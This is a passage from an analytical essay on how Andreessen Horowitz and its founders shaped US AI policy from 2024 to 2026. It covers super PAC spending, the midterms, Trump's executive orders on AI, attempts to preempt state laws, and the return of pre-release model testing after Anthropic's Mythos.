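Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, disputed the claim that the administration planned to let only a few companies build AI. "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing," he said on Bari Weiss's podcast, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He said that OpenAI and other companies had met with the administration but had never heard such a plan, and he doubted that the administration was competent enough to carry one out. Altman was not describing a16z's meeting, and OpenAI would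 presumably have been one of the favoured companies, so he had a reason to deny the claim. Still, his denial carries some weight, because somebody would have had to tell the chosen companies about the plan.

The administration's public actions also fit poorly with the story. In July 2024, Raimondo's department advised against restricting the release of open models and recommended that the government monitor their risks instead. The administration's January 2025 export rule covered the weights of the most advanced closed models and exempted open ones. A private plan for a second term could have been harsher, but Andreessen has produced no document describing one.

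Most likely, officials predicted that the industry would become concentrated, perhaps with some approval, one of them made an alarming comparison with nuclear secrecy, and Andreessen took this for a settled plan. His fear may well have been sincere. He thought he had already seen the same thing happen to crypto, with regulators suing companies without defining the rules and banks closing founders' accounts. But his claim that the threat to AI made the firm realise it "had to get involved in politics" does not fit the dates, because Horowitz had announced the firm's political spending in December 2023, five months before the trip.

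In March 2026 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, circulated Andreessen's account again during the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, and the conservative campaign group MRC Free Speech America (2026) took it up. Sacks added that the officials responsible now worked for Anthropic, but he offered no new evidence about what anyone had said in May 2024.

### Advising the transition

Andreessen told The Free Press that he had spent about half his time since the election at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's home in Florida. The Hoover interviewer said Andreessen was advising Trump, Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy there, and newspapers reported that he was also interviewing and recruiting candidates for government jobs. Musk and Ramaswamy were then setting up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a project to cut federal spending and staff, and Andreessen called himself its "unpaid intern".

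Andreessen held no government post, so he could recommend people and argue for policies but not appoint anyone or sign an order. It is hard to tell from outside which of his suggestions Trump would have followed anyway. Musk and Sacks also had influence with Trump, and they agreed with Andreessen about much of what Biden had done.

Two of Andreessen's colleagues did take office, though only one had a job in AI policy. In December 2024, Trump named Sriram Krishnan, a general partner at a16z, as senior White House policy adviser on AI. By 2025 Krishnan was promoting exports of American chips and software, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership*. In July 2025, the Senate confirmed Scott Kupor, the first employee Andreessen and Horowitz hired, as director of the Office of Personnel Management, which sets employment rules for the federal civil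 service.

Trump also chose Brian Quintenz, the head of policy at a16z's crypto arm, to lead the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, but withdrew the nomination in the autumn of 2025 after other crypto investors objected to him.

*Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026) describes a16z as a key adviser on AI to White House officials and to Republican aides in Congress. Such advice can give the firm influence without placing its people in government. It most needed help in Congress, because only Congress could securely override the states.

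### Leading the Future

In August 2025, a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investor Ron Conway launched a super PAC called Leading the Future with about $100 million. Conway, an old ally of Newsom, had reportedly lobbied against SB 1047. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to Fortune's review of the filings, cited by Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Andreessen's contribution was more than five times the $4.5 million that The Free Press found he had given to pro-Trump super PACs.

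The group wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state AI laws. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), it also set out to punish lawmakers who pushed for state rules. It copied Fairshake, a crypto super PAC that a16z also helps fund. Fairshake collects far more money than any single race needs, spends heavily against a few opponents, and gives smaller sums to friendly candidates in both parties. The strategy is meant to work mainly by making other politicians avoid the subject after they see what happened to a colleague.

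Leading the Future chose to make an example of Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for frontier developers, and was running for Congress in a Manhattan primary. The group spent more than $8.1 million against him. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards and has backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million for him by Stan's count. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million for the two networks, out of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries.

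Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The spending therefore did not keep a supporter of AI regulation out of that seat. It may have been more effective as a warning to other politicians, although Bores said it "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

By autumn the group was in trouble. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found that it had reported no new donations for the quarter ending in September. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff, and an aide to Conway said Conway regretted donating. The group also strayed from its purpose by spending $200,000 to support Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

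The other side was still raising money. Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, who was running for Congress in San Francisco. Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, announced $1.65 million in donations and $4 million in spending.

### The midterm results

Leading the Future mostly stayed out of the races that would decide control of Congress. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on the general election, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis of federal filings. Sledge found that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future ultimately spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats.

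The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

The Senate result is poor evidence of what voters thought about AI, because Republicans did badly nearly everywhere. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), which uses filings up to 13 November, calculates that only 3% of the $345 million spent by the main Republican super PAC for Senate races backed a winner, compared with all of the $281 million spent by its Democratic counterpart. Most Republicans supported by the pro-safety network lost too. The ballot measures are better evidence, but they concerned data centres, which use a lot of power and water, and someone can oppose those without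 having any view on preemption.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". White (2026) writes in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of the crypto and AI groups' money in competitive races backed losers, "though you wouldn't know it from what the industries are saying". Fairshake's spokesman, for example, claimed victories in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. White counts wins in all 74 races where Fairshake's candidate was already the favourite, but in only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A group that puts most of its general-election money into safe seats, as Leading the Future did, can achieve a high win rate in the same way. Leading the Future's best-supported claim to success is probably that Bores is not in Congress.

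The group's financial totals are uncertain. Hashim and Irwin report that it had spent $28.4 million by mid-October and had over $20 million left, while Bot Mutiny reports $34 million in cash across the whole network. They may have counted different affiliates. Sledge found that the group had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, so the filings may not show who finally received that money. A watchdog says this practice breaks disclosure rules.

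White's tracker puts spending by all AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future seems to have accounted for well under half of that. Opponents of safety rules had expected no rival spending, but they were probably outspent. In October even Altman, whose company's president was one of Leading the Future's largest donors, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

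### Access or policy

Techdirt argues that the founders never cared much about policy and backed Trump because he offered them access. The podcast contains plenty of evidence for this. Andreessen and Horowitz talk at length about the meetings they were refused, then about having dinner with Trump and taking Ivanka Trump and her children to see the magician David Copperfield. Techdirt also points out that Andreessen sits on Meta's board, an odd position for a champion of small companies. Horowitz's gift to Harris also seems to support Techdirt's explanation, since he cited friendship as the reason and she had promised him nothing on AI.

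A desire for access does not explain the a16z founders' support for Trump or for Leading the Future very well. They had already met Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary, and came away angry at what they heard. If they had wanted only meetings, they would have had less to complain about. By August 2025, a former a16z partner was advising the White House on AI, and Andreessen could presumably reach officials himself. The founders still put $50 million into Leading the Future, a group devoted to one legislative aim, and some of its money went to Democratic primaries, which was unlikely to please Trump.

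Financial interest explains more than either access or principle does on its own. It explains the founders' positions on the tax, the crypto cases and state AI laws, and also why they wanted access in the first place. It does not fully explain how far they went on AI. OpenAI and Anthropic had far more directly at stake in AI rules than a16z did, and Anthropic funded the other side. An investor who thought a catastrophe possible might have accepted a light federal safety law in exchange for getting rid of fifty state ones. Andreessen had already argued that the risk was close to zero, and on that view he had no reason to accept even a light safety law.

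## How federal AI policy moved away from safety in 2025, and what changed in 2026

### What changed in law and what changed in language

The founders got their main request on AI almost at once. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, along with a long list of Biden's other orders, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Developers of the largest models no longer had to tell the government about their training runs or share their safety tests. The order had also given instructions to federal agencies, and Trump's officials now had to decide which of that work to keep.

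Three days later Trump signed the replacement, Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He made "global AI dominance" the aim of US policy and told officials to suspend, revise or rescind anything done under Biden's order that conflicted with that aim. He gave the budget office 60 days to rewrite two memoranda on how the government uses and buys AI, and he asked for an action plan within 180 days. The new order puts no duty on developers, and safety comes up only in the title of the order he had revoked.

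Vice President JD Vance presented this change abroad at a summit in Paris on 11 February. He said he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. The transcript, Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), contains several of a16z's arguments. Vance said that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents", promised a level playing field for "big tech, little tech", and rejected an "overly precautionary" regime. The United States also declined to sign the summit's declaration, which more than 60 countries backed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). Neither the speech nor the declaration was legally binding.

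In June the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under Biden, the institute had tested models by agreement with companies and had no power to restrict them, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that innovators would "no longer be limited" by its standards. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) keeps the voluntary agreements and the testing, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also directs CAISI to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

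Observers disagreed about how much the new name mattered. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the change as a new name for the same core mission. Carvao was right about the priorities, but the testing work continued, and the White House came to need it in 2026.

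The AI Action Plan of 23 July is a list of recommendations to federal agencies and has no legal force of its own. Much of it is deregulatory. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House asks agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, to review the Federal Trade Commission's investigations under Biden, and to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk. The White House also encourages open models, partly because startups can use them without depending on a provider of closed models.

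Yet the plan contains a good deal of safety work. It concedes that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and it proposes a research programme on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and on keeping AI systems under control. It asks CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks. It also calls for requiring federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers, and for enforcing this requirement instead of relying on promises. *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI safeguards, praises several of these measures for increasing oversight.

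None of these measures would require companies to test a model before releasing it. Andreessen had accepted in June 2023 that criminals and terrorists would misuse AI, and he wanted the government to work with industry against them. He could have endorsed nearly all of the plan's safety work without changing his views.

### The attempts to override state laws

Three weeks before the Action Plan, a16z lost its most important fight in Congress, over a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that it had supported. The House had passed the moratorium as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Senators tried tying it to broadband money and then shortening it, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. The opponents included Republicans who wanted to keep state laws protecting children and musicians, so the vote is weak evidence of what senators thought about catastrophic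 risk.

The Action Plan was accordingly cautious. The White House asked agencies to limit AI funding to states with burdensome rules, but said it did not want to interfere with "prudent" state laws. In December Trump went further. In an order published by the Federal Register (2025), he told the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the most onerous ones. States on the list would lose access to some of their remaining federal broadband money. He also asked the federal communications and trade regulators to look for ways to preempt state rules, and his advisers to draft a bill for Congress. The bill was not to override state laws on child safety, data centres or the states' own use of AI.

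The order can do little on its own against state laws such as California's SB 53. If the Commerce Department lists SB 53, California may lose broadband money and the Justice Department may sue, but AI companies in California still have to publish their safety protocols unless a judge blocks the law or Congress overrides it. Paul Lekas, a software industry lobbyist, had told Construction Dive in discussing the Action Plan that without Congress the executive branch could do only "limited things" to make states change their laws.

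a16z welcomed the December order as a first step and asked Congress to finish the job. The firm proposed a federal law that would stop states from regulating how companies develop models, but let them punish harmful uses. It was also willing to have developers publish some basic facts about their models, a small concession compared with the testing and audits in SB 1047.

Congress had not passed a preemption law by early December 2026. In spring 2026, Trump's officials were still pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop bills on AI safety and transparency, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. This suggests that the order had not settled the matter.

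### How much came from Andreessen and a16z

Some of the administration's language very probably came from a16z, directly or through people who had picked it up. "Little tech" was the firm's term, and Vance used it seven months after the firm published its Little Tech Agenda. Andreessen had also invested in the venture capital fund that Vance ran before he entered politics. In the December order, Trump complained that fifty sets of state rules are hardest on startups and that some states regulate beyond their borders, as a16z had complained about SB 1047.

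In March 2025 the firm also sent the White House formal comments on the planned Action Plan, asking the federal government to regulate harmful uses of AI instead of its development and to stop states from regulating development too. Sriram Krishnan, the former a16z partner, then played a central role in the plan, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*. The plan's support for open models and for startups' access to computing is probably the best candidate for a policy change made by a16z's people.

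But the firm was one of about 10,000 commenters. OpenAI and Google also asked for relief from state AI laws, and Meta had its own reasons for promoting open models. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses of every kind, called the Paris speech a "much-needed paradigm shift" (Richards, 2025). The ideas were not new, either. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* placed the speech in the tradition of "permissionless innovation", a phrase free-market analysts had used for a decade before the manifesto.

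The timing is also evidence against a16z having caused the largest legal change, because Trump had promised to cancel Biden's order seven months before the firm's founders endorsed him. The 2024 Republican platform, as quoted by Techdirt, called for AI development rooted in "free speech and human flourishing", and Order 14179 also gives "human flourishing" as an aim. The order's wording is easier to trace to the platform than to anything Andreessen wrote.

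David Sacks, a venture capitalist and podcast host, was Trump's chief adviser on AI for the first year and had far more authority than Krishnan. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that he built the original agenda on removing regulatory barriers and treating China, not catastrophic risk, as the main threat. Andreessen had also argued in 2023 that China was a greater threat than catastrophic risk. But Sacks had his own AI investments and his own access to Trump, and nothing suggests he needed the manifesto to reach this view.

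Rivalry with China explains parts of the policy that techno-optimism does not. The Action Plan calls for tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment and for tracking advanced chips after their sale. Free-market believers would normally dislike both measures, but they make sense to someone who wants America to stay ahead. Trump could therefore have adopted most of the 2025 programme because he disliked Biden's rules and wanted to beat China. a16z helped to supply the programme's language and some of its staff, and to give startups more attention in it than the largest companies would have asked for.

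### Mythos and the return of testing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a few partners access to Mythos, a model that is exceptionally good at cybersecurity. Such a model can find software flaws for attackers as well as for the software's owners. By May, Basu writes, the White House was worried enough about Mythos to consider reviewing frontier models before release, an idea from the Biden years that Trump's officials had mocked.

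The first plan allowed 90 days for a review. Sacks and industry leaders told Trump that three months was a very long time in AI and could let China catch up. Trump cancelled the signing in May. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, names Sacks and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg among those who lobbied him. Lawfare reported a fear that voluntary review could turn into a licensing requirement, though one of its sources said simply that Trump "just hates regulation".

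Trump signed a weaker order on 2 June. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release, as Cameron (2026) explains in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. Companies may refuse, and Section 3(c) rules out using the order to create "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", a clause that NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) describes as the most important in the text. On paper, the order is milder than Biden's, which made reporting compulsory.

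In May Krishnan, a former a16z partner, had already brokered an agreement under which Google, Microsoft and xAI would give the government early access to their models, also with a 30-day window. Because he helped to set up pre-release testing, it is hard to treat the firm's alumni as a bloc opposed to all oversight. He left the White House at the end of June to start an outside institution for AI policy.

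On 12 June the administration forced Anthropic to pull its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from the market, according to Lee (2026) in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. It used an export control directive, issued on national security grounds, that barred foreign access to the models. Two weeks later OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the White House was now deciding which companies could use the newest models (reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that it approves releases.

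The 12 June directive was compulsory, while the June order's reviews and Krishnan's agreements are voluntary. The limit on GPT-5.6 was also formally voluntary, but the government's request carried more weight because it had just taken a competitor's models off the market.

In a sarcastic June post, Andreessen praised the order, safety and large compliance industry that regulators would bring, and suggested that earlier regulators would have banned horse-drawn carriages, according to the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive. The post mocked AI regulation in general and was much milder than his response to Biden. Horowitz had compared Biden's approach to outlawing cars, but Biden's officials had collected reports and never withdrawn a model, so the comparison better fits what Trump did in June. Techdirt took the founders' continued loyalty to Trump as proof that they had wanted access all along.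 They may also have judged that Trump would still give them more of what they wanted than any likely successor. By September, Andreessen had a seat on the president's science council, which Sacks co-chaired.

### Improvisation or acceleration

One explanation for the government's actions in June is that deregulation had left it without a better tool. Dean Ball, who helped write the Action Plan as a White House adviser, argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the supposedly voluntary programme had become an involuntary licensing regime. Lawfare criticised the lack of any reliable process behind the decisions. The government also had too few people to do the testing, which critics quoted in Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) blamed on cuts to its security teams by DOGE, the cost-cutting project that Andreessen had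 helped.

In 2024, Horowitz said in the podcast that the government should regulate "when things start happening" and not before. That approach makes an outcome like this more likely, because a government that waits has to write the rules during the emergency, with whatever powers it already has. Still, Biden's order would not have solved the problem. It would probably have given officials Anthropic's test results for Mythos, but Anthropic already had a voluntary testing agreement with the institute, and the order did not set out what to do about a model that looked too dangerous to release.

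Adam Thierer, a free-market analyst, gave a less flattering explanation in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). He thought the priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic", which had been quarrelling with the administration for months. This was plausible in mid-June, but became less so when OpenAI, whose president had helped to fund Leading the Future, had to restrict its model too.

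Basu reads the year differently and calls Trump's doctrine accelerationist throughout. Events in September are good evidence for this. After Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, drew wide attention in Washington with warnings about AI, the hosts of Sacks's podcast, "All-In", portrayed the alarm as an orchestrated campaign by "doomers". Days later Trump phoned in to the podcast's live summit and called fears of an AI catastrophe a "hoax", to loud approval. That remark is closer to the manifesto than anything in the 2025 orders, and it contrasts sharply with what he told the founders over dinner in 2024, when he described AI as "very scary".

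The two accounts can be reconciled because Trump's general rules stayed permissive while his officials intervened in particular cases that frightened them. His advisers were also divided. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael worried about slowing American companies. By October the Commerce Department had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google under the voluntary process, which suggests that the administration did not believe its own talk of a hoax.

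### The September Accord

On 29 September Trump and leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. The Accord followed weeks of bad publicity for the industry, during which the administration usually responded that AI laboratories could police themselves, according to Gold (2026) in *New Trump AI adviser won’t fix industry’s problems*.

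Scott Kupor, a16z's first employee, co-chairs the task force now working out federal AI policy. He told Curi that the worst mistake would be writing rules that assume knowledge of AI will stand still. He and other officials prefer outside audits, with the results going straight to company boards. They argue that securities law gives such audits force, since a company that hid a bad audit from its investors could be sued for misleading them. That threat is real, but it protects shareholders, who may never lose money from a danger that falls mainly on outsiders.

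Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors before those standards exist. a16z had objected to SB 1047 partly because it required audits before anyone had agreed on how to judge AI safety. Unlike SB 1047, the new agreement is not a legal requirement.
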